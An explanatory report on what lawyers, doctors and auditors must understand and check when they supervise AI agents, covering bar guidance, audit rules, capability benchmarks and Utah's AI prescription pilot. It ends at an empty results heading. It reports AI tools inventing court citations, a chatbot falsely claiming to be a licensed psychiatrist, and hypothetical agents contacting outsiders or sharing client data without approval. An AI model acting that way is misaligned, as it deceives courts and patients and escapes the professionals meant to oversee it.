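# Competence standards for professionals who supervise AI agents

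## What a competence standard does and what AI agents change

A competence standard is a rule that states what knowledge, skill and care a licensed professional must bring to a task. Lawyers, doctors, engineers and auditors practise under such standards and answer personally when their work falls short. Clerks, trainees, nurses and technicians have long done much of this work, under rules about how closely the professional must supervise them. AI agents now do a growing share of it. These are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and can use tools or take actions without step-by-step instruction. Regulators are rewriting their standards to settle what a professional must understand about an agent, and how closely they must supervise it, before relying on its output.

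### How a profession sets competence

A licence controls who can enter a profession. Candidates earn it with a degree, an examination and usually a period of supervised practice. They may then do work that the law reserves for licence holders, such as representing a client in court, prescribing medicines, sealing structural drawings or signing an audit opinion. Licensing is usually justified on the grounds that clients cannot judge the work themselves. For example, few patients can tell a good diagnosis from a bad one delivered confidently, so the state vets doctors in advance.

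This check is blunt, since it shows what a person knew on the day they passed. A code of conduct covers the decades that follow. It requires members to keep their knowledge current and to take on only work they can do properly. Its wording is general. A lawyer in California, for example, must bring the learning and skill "reasonably necessary" to the matter. Technical standards supply the detail, such as how much evidence an auditor needs before accepting a figure or what load a beam must carry. Because its wording is general, a code of conduct applied to the use of AI agents from the first day, whereas technical standards need years of drafting to catch up.

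### How a breach comes to judgment

A professional who falls short can face three kinds of proceeding, each with a different test. In a disciplinary proceeding, the regulator examines the professional's conduct. It can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to loss of the licence, even if nobody was harmed. Regulators do allow some leeway. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, says in *Delegation and referral* that it will not treat every departure from its standards as serious.

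Negligence is a civil claim for compensation. The injured client or patient must show that the professional owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused a loss. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent member of the same profession would have done in the same circumstances. English courts long applied the Bolam test, from a 1957 hospital case, under which a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. Since a 1997 House of Lords decision, a judge may reject such a practice if it does not withstand logical analysis. Codes of conduct affect negligence claims only indirectly. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, for instance, a breach of the rules does not by itself give anyone a claim, but it may count as evidence that a lawyer fell below the standard of care.

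The standard of care depends on what competent peers do, so it is hard to define where peers have no established practice. That is roughly the case with AI agents, so regulators' guidance matters more here than it would in an older field.

The remaining route is court sanction, in which judges punish misconduct in their own proceedings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, the judge fined lawyers $5,000 after they relied on six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Sanctions and discipline over AI use are becoming more common, according to *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use*, a briefing by the US law firm Wilson Elser.

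### Delegating a task and keeping the responsibility

Professionals may delegate tasks to someone else. The actual rules on delegation are more careful than the common summary, which is that professionals may not delegate responsibility along with the task. The reasoning behind that summary is based on the licence. The state vetted one person, the client relied on that vetting, and only that person has a licence to lose.

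Under the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015), a lawyer who supervises a legal assistant must make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the assistant's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's obligations. The lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct if the lawyer ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. The official comment adds that lawyers should be responsible for their assistants' work product. The duty is therefore broad but limited, and vendors who describe it as absolute overstate it.

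Medicine goes further towards sharing accountability. A doctor who delegates is accountable for the decision to delegate, the instructions, the steps taken to keep the patient safe and, if in charge of the patient, the overall management of care. A doctor who has done all that properly is not accountable for what the colleague then does or fails to do. The General Medical Council (GMC) can limit the doctor's accountability in this way because the colleague is accountable too, and is usually on a statutory register. In UK audit, delegating transfers no responsibility. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the audit regulator, states in a summary of its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* that the firm and the engagement partner, who leads the audit, keep full responsibility for the audit's quality.

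An AI agent fits the audit version easily but the medical version badly, because it has no registration that a tribunal could take away. A vendor may owe damages under a contract, but that is a commercial matter between companies. The GMC wrote its delegation guidance about colleagues, so the share of accountability a colleague would have carried presumably stays with the doctor.

### What separates an agent from a chatbot

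A lawyer acting for someone hurt in a road accident might use a chatbot to summarise a hospital report. The lawyer pastes in the report, asks for a summary, reads it, corrects a date and copies the text into a letter. The lawyer is involved in every step, and nothing leaves the office until the lawyer sends it.

With one instruction, the lawyer asks an agent to prepare the medical chronology, get any missing records and send the result to the insurer. The agent opens the client's folder, makes a plan, reads several thousand pages and drafts the chronology. It finds a gap in the records and emails the hospital. It enters a reminder in the case-management system, sends the chronology to the insurer and marks the task complete. By the time the lawyer looks, two outside organisations have received confidential information and the firm's records have changed. If the chronology leaves out a note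 about an earlier back injury, it will still read well.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) also distinguishes agentic systems by their ability to pursue a goal across multiple steps without step-by-step human instruction, sometimes with freedom over how to get there. A large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind a chatbot, typically acts as what the FRC calls the orchestrator. It interprets the goal, plans the work, combines the results from other components and manages repeated attempts. Each of these tasks can go wrong separately. The orchestrator can miss part of the goal at the outset. It can also lose the goal gradually, because the model can hold only so much text at once. A long run may compress the original instruction several times, and its meaning can drift. Small early errors can grow as later steps build on them.

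### Four duties of supervision

Supervision here includes choosing an agent and watching it work. It divides into four duties: understanding the tool, limiting what it may do, checking its work, and answering for the result. All four appear, though not under those names, in the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the bar revised to cover agents at the request of the state's Supreme Court.

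The bar expects a lawyer to have a reasonable understanding of a system's capabilities, data sources and limitations before deploying it. For an agent, the bar also expects the lawyer to understand when it may act without prompting. This knowledge becomes outdated as vendors update their models, so the bar asks for periodic reassessment.

Limiting an agent means deciding which folders it can open, whether it can send anything outside the firm and which actions need a person's approval. Older rules about checking drafts have no close equivalent. The National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article by the legal-software company Filevine, proposes a rule that no agent may email a client, an opponent or a court until a person releases the message. Filevine sells such systems and has an interest in making them sound controllable, but the rule would have stopped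 the chronology in the example above from reaching the insurer unread.

Checking takes two forms, which people often treat as one. Output review means checking an agent's finished work before anyone relies on it. Run-time oversight means watching or authorising the agent's steps while it works, usually at control points. These are set moments when the agent must wait for a person to inspect, authorise or redirect it. The FRC suggests placing them when an intermediate result is ready, before certain kinds of action, or after a fixed amount of time or activity.

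Output review and run-time oversight catch different errors. Output review suits a memo in which every claim has a source the reader can open. It comes too late for an email that has already been sent, and it is weak at catching omissions. Filevine's article gives the example of an agent that misapplies a filter for legally privileged documents and so leaves a key document out of the set going to the other side. A reviewer who reads the whole set will find nothing wrong with it, but a control point after the filtering step would show someone the list of excluded documents. Run-time oversight, however, requires the person approving a step to understand it. The FRC warns that decisions at control points can damage the output if the person lacks the relevant technical knowledge or shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over contrary evidence or one's own judgment.

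Technology changes a professional's duty to answer for the result less than any other duty. California lawyers remain fully responsible for work produced with AI, even if no one was directing the system when it made the mistake. In a footnote, the state bar bases the duty to supervise "technological agents" on the lawyer's own competence. On the bar's reading, a lawyer who cannot supervise an agent is therefore failing at legal practice as well as office management.

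### How capable agents are in late 2026

The best-known measure is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which an agent succeeds with a given reliability, commonly 50% (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays press coverage of the update, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

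An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon of a little over two hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A supervisor who knows which tasks fall in the failing third can keep the agent away from them. METR's original tasks were mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and nearly everything a client brings to a professional is messier than that.

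AI models do less well on tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the evaluations AI models designed for them to be useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But the gap is closing. METR now rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

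AI agents' scores vary widely across tests built from professional work. In a July 2026 benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, agents completed about one in four real work tasks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). In November the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which simulates complete assignments in fields such as chip design and quantitative finance. No model scored above 12%, according to Le Fil IA's *Aucun agent IA ne dépasse 12 % sur le nouveau benchmark* (2026). But in a study described in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience scored about 37% on four month-end closing tasks, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts.

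Much of the difference comes from how much of the job the test includes. Barton's tasks were well defined and rewarded close attention to files, which is what models do best. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company, and because the requirements compounded, a single missed number could ruin a score. The study comes from Mercor, which builds AI benchmarks, and Barton is open about these limits. They make 37% a poor estimate of how good accountants are at their jobs, but the agent still did better on this kind of work than the best accountant in the study.

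An example from another vendor shows what an agent can omit when a task is neatly defined. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gain. It did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which matters a good deal if a sale might be delayed. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, so a reviewer will notice the omission only if they already know the rule.

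### Where the old assumptions give way

The delegation rules were written with people in mind. The comment to the Massachusetts rule lists secretaries, investigators, law student interns and paraprofessionals. For outside help, it makes the efforts required of the lawyer depend partly on the helper's education, experience and reputation. The GMC tells doctors that a colleague's role, grade and training offer some reassurance, and that they should encourage the colleague to ask questions. Credentials and experience are sensible proxies for a person's competence because people's abilities tend to be correlated. A trainee who can reconcile a difficult ledger can generally be trusted to add up a column. An agent that scores 100% on a month-end close may still fail most complete assignments, so strong performance on one task is a much weaker guide to how it will do on the next.

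Two further assumptions were so safe that nobody needed to write them down. One was that assistants work at about the speed a supervisor can read. Claude Opus 5 finished each of Barton's tasks in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. If checking a task properly takes 30 minutes, the low end of that range, a reviewer could check 16 tasks in an eight-hour day, while a single agent would complete at least 48. The firm would need at least three reviewers for every agent and would lose most of the saving.

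The other was that the supervisor could redo the work if necessary. The FRC still relies on this when it suggests that a reviewer form an independent view to compare with some or all of the output. On Barton's four tasks, an accountant who did so would often have disagreed with the agent and been wrong every time. Tracing a figure back to its source is easier than finding it unaided, so review may still have some value on such tasks, but the reviewer's own answer can no longer be the reference for judging the agent's.

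Regulators have so far responded differently. The State Bar of California holds lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice and filings, and asks for more oversight as a system becomes more autonomous. The FRC lets auditors review less where a tool has consistently tested well and staff know how to use it.

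## What bar rules ask of lawyers

A lawyer's duty to understand AI agents comes from a general duty of competence that long predates them. In the United States, lawyers answer to the courts of the states that license them. Most states base their rules of conduct on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary body. The Model Rules are not binding until a state's highest court adopts them. Model Rule 1.1 requires a lawyer to bring the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the work.

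### From a comment on technology to texts on agents

In 2012 the ABA amended Comment 8, part of the official commentary on Rule 1.1, to specify that lawyers' existing duty to keep abreast of changes in the law and its practice includes "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". The amendment mostly spelled out what was already required. Oregon had disciplined a lawyer as early as 2008 for failing to understand a federal court's compulsory electronic filing system. Washington State adopted the ABA's wording in 2016, according to the Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025).

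Lawyers need only a modest level of knowledge. The Washington bar expects a baseline understanding of a tool and reasonable proficiency with it, and advises lawyers to get technical help evaluating a vendor when they don't understand the details. The ABA's ethics committee applied the same idea to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024). Muchman (2024), a member of that committee, explains that lawyers need not become AI experts but must reasonably understand the capabilities and limits of any tool they choose to use. They can usually become competent by studying on their own, working with a competent colleague or consulting an expert.

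Muchman thought it was too early to say that competent lawyers must use generative AI. Two years later, the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) predicted that familiarity with AI would become part of basic competence as law schools began to require it. If Alabama is right, even a lawyer who avoids agents will have to consider how to supervise them.

Bar associations began addressing AI agents in earnest in 2026. Oregon published an opinion in February, California revised its guidance in May, and Alabama's opinion covers both agents and chatbots. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include a separate guideline on agentic AI and "systems authorized to act".

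Most of these texts are advice on how existing rules apply, and Alabama's bar states that AI creates no new ethical duties. Some proposals would amend the rules. In 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court took comments on a proposal to revise Comment 8 and add a Comment 9 (Pogoriler, 2025, *Comment on Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct*). A New York City Bar Association committee wants a national framework written into the Model Rules (Law360, *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*).

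### Supervising people who use AI

Two further Model Rules cover supervision. Under Rule 5.1, partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to run the firm so that its lawyers follow the rules, and a lawyer who directly supervises another lawyer has a similar duty. Rule 5.3 sets the same kinds of duties for supervising people who are not lawyers. The Washington bar reads both rules as covering outside contractors and vendors too. For AI, it reads them as calling for training everyone who uses the tools and evaluating the vendor's contractual promises and technical safeguards.

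The Washington State Bar Association illustrates the rules with a fictional senior partner, Anne, who gives her whole firm a new research tool with only a brief introductory email. An associate, Gabe, uses it to draft a motion in a divorce case. Anne, busy with a trial, glances at the motion and files it. The judge finds that the tool invented several of the cited authorities. The bar faults Anne for her cursory review, her trust in the tool, inadequate training and the lack of a clear policy. A more careful reading of the motion would not have fixed the last two failures, which occurred before Gabe started drafting.

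The State Bar of California tells junior lawyers that they must not use an AI agent in a way that breaches their own obligations, even when a supervisor directs them to.

### California's guidance and its unfinished rules

California has gone into the most detail on agents. In a letter of 22 August 2025, the state Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider both moving its 2023 AI guidance into the official comments on the rules and adding guidance on agents. According to Mohebbi and Brewer's *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (2026), the bar's working group watched live demonstrations of agents before redrafting the guidance.

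The resulting guidance divides competence into two duties. Before deploying a system, a lawyer must have a reasonable understanding of it, which for an agent includes the safeguards needed to prevent errors. Once the system is in use, the lawyer must exercise independent judgment by reviewing, verifying and correcting its output.

The bar states explicitly that competence requires a lawyer to keep control of strategy as well as catch fabricated material. Agents make that control harder to keep because they put legal steps in order and decide which issues come first. For example, an agent drafting a complaint chooses which claims to include, and a lawyer who carefully edits the draft may never think about the claims the agent left out.

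The guidance requires more oversight as autonomy increases, but it gives no scale for measuring either. Its prohibitions are more precise. A lawyer must not let an agent give legal advice or make substantive legal determinations without meaningful supervision and review. An agent must not send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. However reliable the agent is, a lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and the agent may not communicate with the court at all.

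Lawyers must also reassess a system whenever they use it for a new kind of legal task, which matters because agents perform unevenly across tasks. The bar lets lawyers who bill by the hour charge for time spent reviewing AI output, but on a flat fee the firm bears the cost.

All this is guidance, and the comments that would attach it to the rules are still in draft and have changed. The first version of the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was open for public comment until 4 May. *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (Dent, 2026) quotes that version's new comment on Rule 1.1, which would have required a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client.

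After reading the responses, the State Bar of California's ethics committee approved a different text on 12 June. The new proposal called for lawyers to exercise professional judgment over "all aspects" of their use of technology, including inputs and outputs. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) described this as a broader competence requirement. The new text covers more of the process, but it drops the express duty to verify every output and keeps verification only for legal citations. In its comment on client communication, the first draft required lawyers to tell clients about AI use that posed a significant risk or materially affected the work. The second only asked lawyers to evaluate whether they needed to tell clients.

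That consultation closed on 6 August. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists the amendments under a new consultation, open until 12 January 2027. So as of December 2026, California has not adopted them, and adoption would still need the state Supreme Court's approval.

*California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI, though they may still use it for assistance. They must take reasonable steps to verify its output and make reasonable efforts to correct errors in what they use. They may not file any paper containing a citation that they have not personally verified. AI errors prompted the law, but the law firm Holland & Knight points out that this rule covers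 every citation, including those from an associate, a paralegal or an old brief.

### Supervising the vendor or supervising the agent

Rule 5.3 deals with the conduct of people, so bar associations have had to decide how to classify AI agents. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (Formal Opinion 2026-208, 2026) concerns agents that talk to prospective clients on a firm's website. It describes a firm that gives an agent the goal of engaging someone as a client. The agent creates three others: one to gather the person's details, one to draft an engagement letter and one to update the firm's client records. One of them might send the letter to further that goal without telling the lawyer. In Oregon, whether a lawyer-client relationship exists depends on what the client reasonably believes, so the firm could acquire a client whom no lawyer had agreed to represent.

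The Oregon bar's main approach is to treat the chatbot's vendor as an outside service provider under Rule 5.3. Lawyers should check the vendor's references and credentials, understand its security policies and hiring practices, and use confidentiality agreements. *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), an article on the Washington bar's blog, NWSidebar, interprets the opinion as requiring lawyers to supervise the provider, but not as treating the agent itself as an assistant.

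That reading fits most of the opinion. Near the end, however, the Oregon bar also cites Rule 5.3 in calling it "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for an agent's autonomous actions. An earlier Oregon opinion, from 2025, treated generative AI much like a nonlawyer assistant, according to Internet for Lawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers’ Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026).

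California instead bases the duty to supervise an agent on the lawyer's own competence. This approach avoids the question of whether software can count as an assistant, and it also covers a firm that builds its own agent and has no vendor to supervise.

California's approach works better in Oregon's example. A vendor with excellent references and careful hiring can still sell an agent that sends the engagement letter too early. An approval step before the letter goes out would prevent this, but Oregon only recommends one. Checking the vendor is more useful for things a lawyer cannot observe, such as whether the vendor passes client data to other companies.

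Basing the duty on competence can limit discipline, however. California's Rule 1.1 covers only failures that are intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated. A lawyer who carelessly approves one bad agent action may therefore not have broken the rule, though the client could still sue for negligence. New York has combined the approaches, with one guideline that covers nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems together and another that covers agents.

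### Whether a familiar tool needs less checking

In Opinion 512, the ABA's committee said that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, so document review needs more checking than brainstorming. The committee accepted that a tool built for legal work may need less independent verification, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. It gave the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries, the lawyer need not necessarily read all the rest.

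The Mississippi Bar followed the ABA's approach in Opinion 267 of November 2024. Other bars give lawyers less discretion. Texas's ethics committee advises lawyers to verify the accuracy of any response from a generative AI tool, and Pennsylvania's bar associations require them to verify all citations and legal analysis, as Internet for Lawyers records. California expects lawyers to review and approve all outputs.

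A good argument for the ABA's position is that lawyers have limited attention, and a rule that requires the same scrutiny of a reformatted table and a settlement recommendation will waste much of it. Morris (2026), a Los Angeles lawyer writing in a personal capacity, makes a similar argument in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC’s June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, submitted to California's ethics committee (COPRAC). Morris considers both "verify every word" and "review only the final output" unworkable in some settings.

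Experience with a tool can mislead. In another of the Washington bar's illustrations, a lawyer named Lola uses a tool that her firm has trained and tested. It usually performs consistently, so she becomes complacent about checking it. The bar uses her mainly to illustrate poor communication with clients, but a loose reading of the ABA's allowance would excuse her complacency. Experience is evidence of accuracy only if someone was checking at the time, because a lawyer who has stopped checking will mistake unnoticed errors for correct answers.

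The contract example is more convincing because it involves an actual test, but the size of the test matters. If a lawyer checks 30 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors, the tool could still be getting nearly one in ten wrong, by the usual standard of 95% confidence. To rule out an error rate above about 1%, the lawyer would need to check around 300 and find no errors. The result would hold only for similar contracts and the same version of the tool. A documented test of this kind is a sound reason to check less, unlike a general feeling that the tool has been reliable.

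### Discipline and sanctions for invented citations

Most of the cases so far concern a simpler failure, in which a lawyer files AI-generated authorities without looking them up. In *People v. Crabill*, a Colorado disciplinary case from November 2023, one such filing led to several rule violations. The lawyer used ChatGPT to help draft a motion in a civil case and filed it without checking the cases it cited, some of which did not exist. The lawyer discovered the problem but did not tell the court. When the judge questioned the citations at a hearing, the lawyer blamed a legal intern and did not admit using ChatGPT until days later.

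Colorado's disciplinary judge found that the lawyer had breached the duties of competence, diligence and candour to the court. The judge suspended the lawyer for a year and a day, with 90 days to be served and the rest stayed on condition of completing two years' probation. The failure to check was serious in itself, but the lawyer's silence and false explanation made the case much worse.

In the 2025 federal case *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota's attorney general learned that an expert declaration the office had filed cited academic articles that AI had invented. The attorney general told the court, which struck out the declaration. The case shows that invented references can reach a court through a witness, even when the lawyers have checked their own research.

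Ignorance of the technology has not worked as a defence. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the court sanctioned a lawyer who claimed not to have understood how ChatGPT worked. California's regulators have also started to bring cases, and in April 2026 the State Bar publicised three discipline matters involving AI misuse and fabricated authorities, Mohebbi and Brewer report. According to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*, a State Bar judge refused to send one lawyer accused of using nonexistent citations to an alternative discipline programme, and doubted there could be any grounds for doing so.

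### Why citations are easier to check than reasoning

Courts catch invented citations because anyone can check whether a case exists by consulting a public record that the AI tool did not write. An opponent or a judge's clerk can find the error in minutes without knowing much about the dispute.

Each further check takes more expertise. Holland & Knight suggests that verification may also mean confirming that an authority is still good law and that it supports the point the lawyer cites it for. A research service can flag a case that a later court has overruled, but someone has to read the case to decide whether it supports the point. California's draft comment on candour would also require lawyers to check that they have not misstated an authority or taken it out of context.

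A memo can have accurate citations and still reach a wrong conclusion. Suppose an agent advises that a client in California has a year left to sue over a broken written contract. It correctly cites the state's usual four-year limit, and every case in the memo is real and relevant. But the contract contains a clause that reduces the period to one year, so the client's time has run out. Checking the citations would not reveal the error. A lawyer would have to know that such clauses can be enforceable and look for one in the contract.

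Morris describes invented citations as a visible symptom of a wider problem. An AI system can produce accurate text and still leave out a decisive record, work from incomplete sources or build in assumptions that the lawyer adopts without noticing.

Senate Bill 574 makes the same distinction. It imposes an absolute duty to verify citations but requires only reasonable steps for other AI output. This is sensible drafting, because a legislature can fairly require perfection where it is easy to achieve. But it also means the clearest rule covers the errors that others were most likely to catch anyway.

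### Reviewing an agent that takes hundreds of steps

The California bar lists preparing discovery responses, in which a party answers its opponent's requests for information and documents, as one example of agent work. An agent doing this might run 60 searches, open 300 documents, decide whether each one is relevant and legally privileged, and draft 25 written responses, which adds up to at least 385 steps. Under the bar's guidance, the lawyer must review and approve "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings".

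The 25 responses are clearly outputs, and the lawyer can read them. The 300 judgments about documents are presumably decisions, and checking them at one minute each would take five hours, which is tedious but possible. The searches are the hardest to check, because a list of search terms does not show which documents the searches missed. A lawyer who wanted to verify them fully would have to redo much of the work.

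Morris identifies the same ambiguity in the draft comment's phrase "all aspects". Read literally, it could require lawyers to reconstruct technical operations they cannot meaningfully inspect. If it means only the finished product, it may be too weak for a high-stakes autonomous process. Morris would limit the duty to "material aspects" and make the amount of review depend on factors such as the importance of the task, the agent's autonomy and access, whether its sources can be traced, whether outsiders will rely on the result, and the likely consequences of an error.

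In the discovery example, this would probably lead a lawyer to read all 25 responses, since they go to the other side. The lawyer would also check the privilege decisions closely, because a disclosed document is hard to take back. The lawyer could check the searches less thoroughly, for example by reading a sample of the documents the agent did not select, and could ignore formatting. A sensible lawyer would supervise a large team of junior reviewers in much the same way.

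A materiality test is weak because the lawyer has to apply it before knowing what went wrong. A document the agent wrongly set aside will look immaterial until someone reads it. The firm also saves money each time it decides a step does not matter. For the test to protect clients, lawyers would have to check a sample of the steps they consider unimportant. Morris lists testing and monitoring among the controls a firm might adopt, but the proposed wording for Rule 1.1 does not require them.

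California's stricter wording makes clear who is responsible, but lawyers using agents on large matters will not fully comply with it. A regulator could then find a breach after almost any serious error, however careful the lawyer had been, and careful lawyers would have no clear way to know in advance that they had done enough.

Morris would also divide the work within a firm. Individual lawyers could reasonably rely on tools the firm had approved unless they saw warning signs, while managers would be responsible for vendor checks, configuration, training and monitoring. This would move part of the burden from individual lawyers under Rule 1.1 to managers under Rule 5.1, who may have the time and technical help to test an agent properly. It would do little for lawyers who practise alone, since they would have to do both jobs.

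## What medical boards ask of doctors

Bar associations can regulate most of what a lawyer does with an AI agent, because the lawyer or the firm usually picks the tool, uses it and files the result. Control is more divided in American medicine. State medical boards license and discipline doctors, the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and hospitals decide which tools their staff use and how to set them up. An AI system that treats patients without a doctor is not clearly the responsibility of any of them. Utah has been testing such a system throughout 2026.

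### What boards can and cannot reach

A medical board's power comes from the licence, so it can discipline a doctor who relies carelessly on an AI recommendation, but it has no authority over the software. A state has to act against the company behind the software instead. Pennsylvania acted against Character.AI after one of its chatbots falsely claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invented licence number. The law firm Baker Donelson describes this as the first state enforcement action against the company for the unauthorised practice of medicine.

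Medical boards do not test software. That falls to the FDA if a program counts as a medical device, which depends partly on whether it supports a clinician's judgment or performs the treatment itself. The consumer group Public Citizen and ten other organisations (2026) cite legal scholars who think a system that prescribes on its own probably is a device. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah's pilot. Utah can relax its own rules but not federal ones, so the pilot depends partly on the FDA not intervening.

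State legislatures are also setting limits. By the end of July 2026, 22 states had enacted 33 of the year's bills on AI in health care, as Tanner reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026). Maine's new law lets mental health professionals use AI for administrative work and limited supplementary purposes, but not for treatment decisions, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

### The Federation's policy and its workgroup

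The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards nationally and, like the American Bar Association, can recommend rules but not impose them. Delegates from its 70 member boards adopted a policy on AI in 2024, which the Federation summarises in *FSMB Releases Recommendations on the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of AI* (2024). The policy applies the ordinary principles of medical professionalism to AI, so doctors are responsible for how they use it. It also recommends mandatory continuing education on AI and gives guidance on easing liability worries that may discourage doctors from using helpful tools.

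That policy dealt with doctors who use AI as an assistant. By 2026 companies were testing systems that might treat a patient with no doctor involved. In May the Federation of State Medical Boards announced a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, especially for tools that work "with limited or no direct physician supervision". The group will examine consumer services, tools built into hospital record systems, and the "sandboxes" in which states relax rules for a trial. Its topics include consent, documentation, the standard of care for AI tools, and "practitioner qualifications and oversight responsibilities". Work on the last topic could lead to a competence standard for doctors who supervise AI, but the Federation gave no date for the group's report.

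### How a request moves through Utah's pilot

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The Office can suspend particular rules for a limited trial if the agency that regulates the industry consents. On 6 January 2026 it announced a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is signed, despite the word "draft" in its title. It lasts 12 months and covers 192 drugs, from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle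 Mello considers most of the drugs low risk, but warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role for it.

A patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the label and checks that the name matches the patient's. It then searches Surescripts, a national prescription network, for any more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a clinician licensed in Utah takes over.

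Next, a chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health, and whether the patient has had the recommended blood tests. The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacy receives a prescription marked as coming from an AI system, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The service costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in an online publication about AI and medicine.

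### Three phases of review, and a waiver for the named doctor

In the pilot's first phase, a doctor reviews every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards. In the third, doctors review only 5–10% of renewals each month.

Accounts differ on how long the first phase lasts. The agreement sets it at 250 patients, followed by 1,000 in the second phase. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, gives 250 renewals for each class of drug. The agreement lists nine classes, so by that count doctors would check up to 2,250 renewals in advance. Checking by class is more cautious, because a good record on blood pressure tablets is weak evidence about blood thinners.

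Utah's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to act against the company for unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This departs sharply from the Federation's policy. In the later phases, a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who had never seen the request. The agreement presumably does not cover the work of reviewing a request, since that goes beyond being the named prescriber. If so, a doctor who reviews requests runs a greater risk of discipline than one who doesn't.

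Patients can still sue, but they may find it hard. According to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) found in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration. The agreement also exempts the company from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The system does log its decisions for review, but this should help regulators more than it helps patients' lawyers.

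### Results to September 2026

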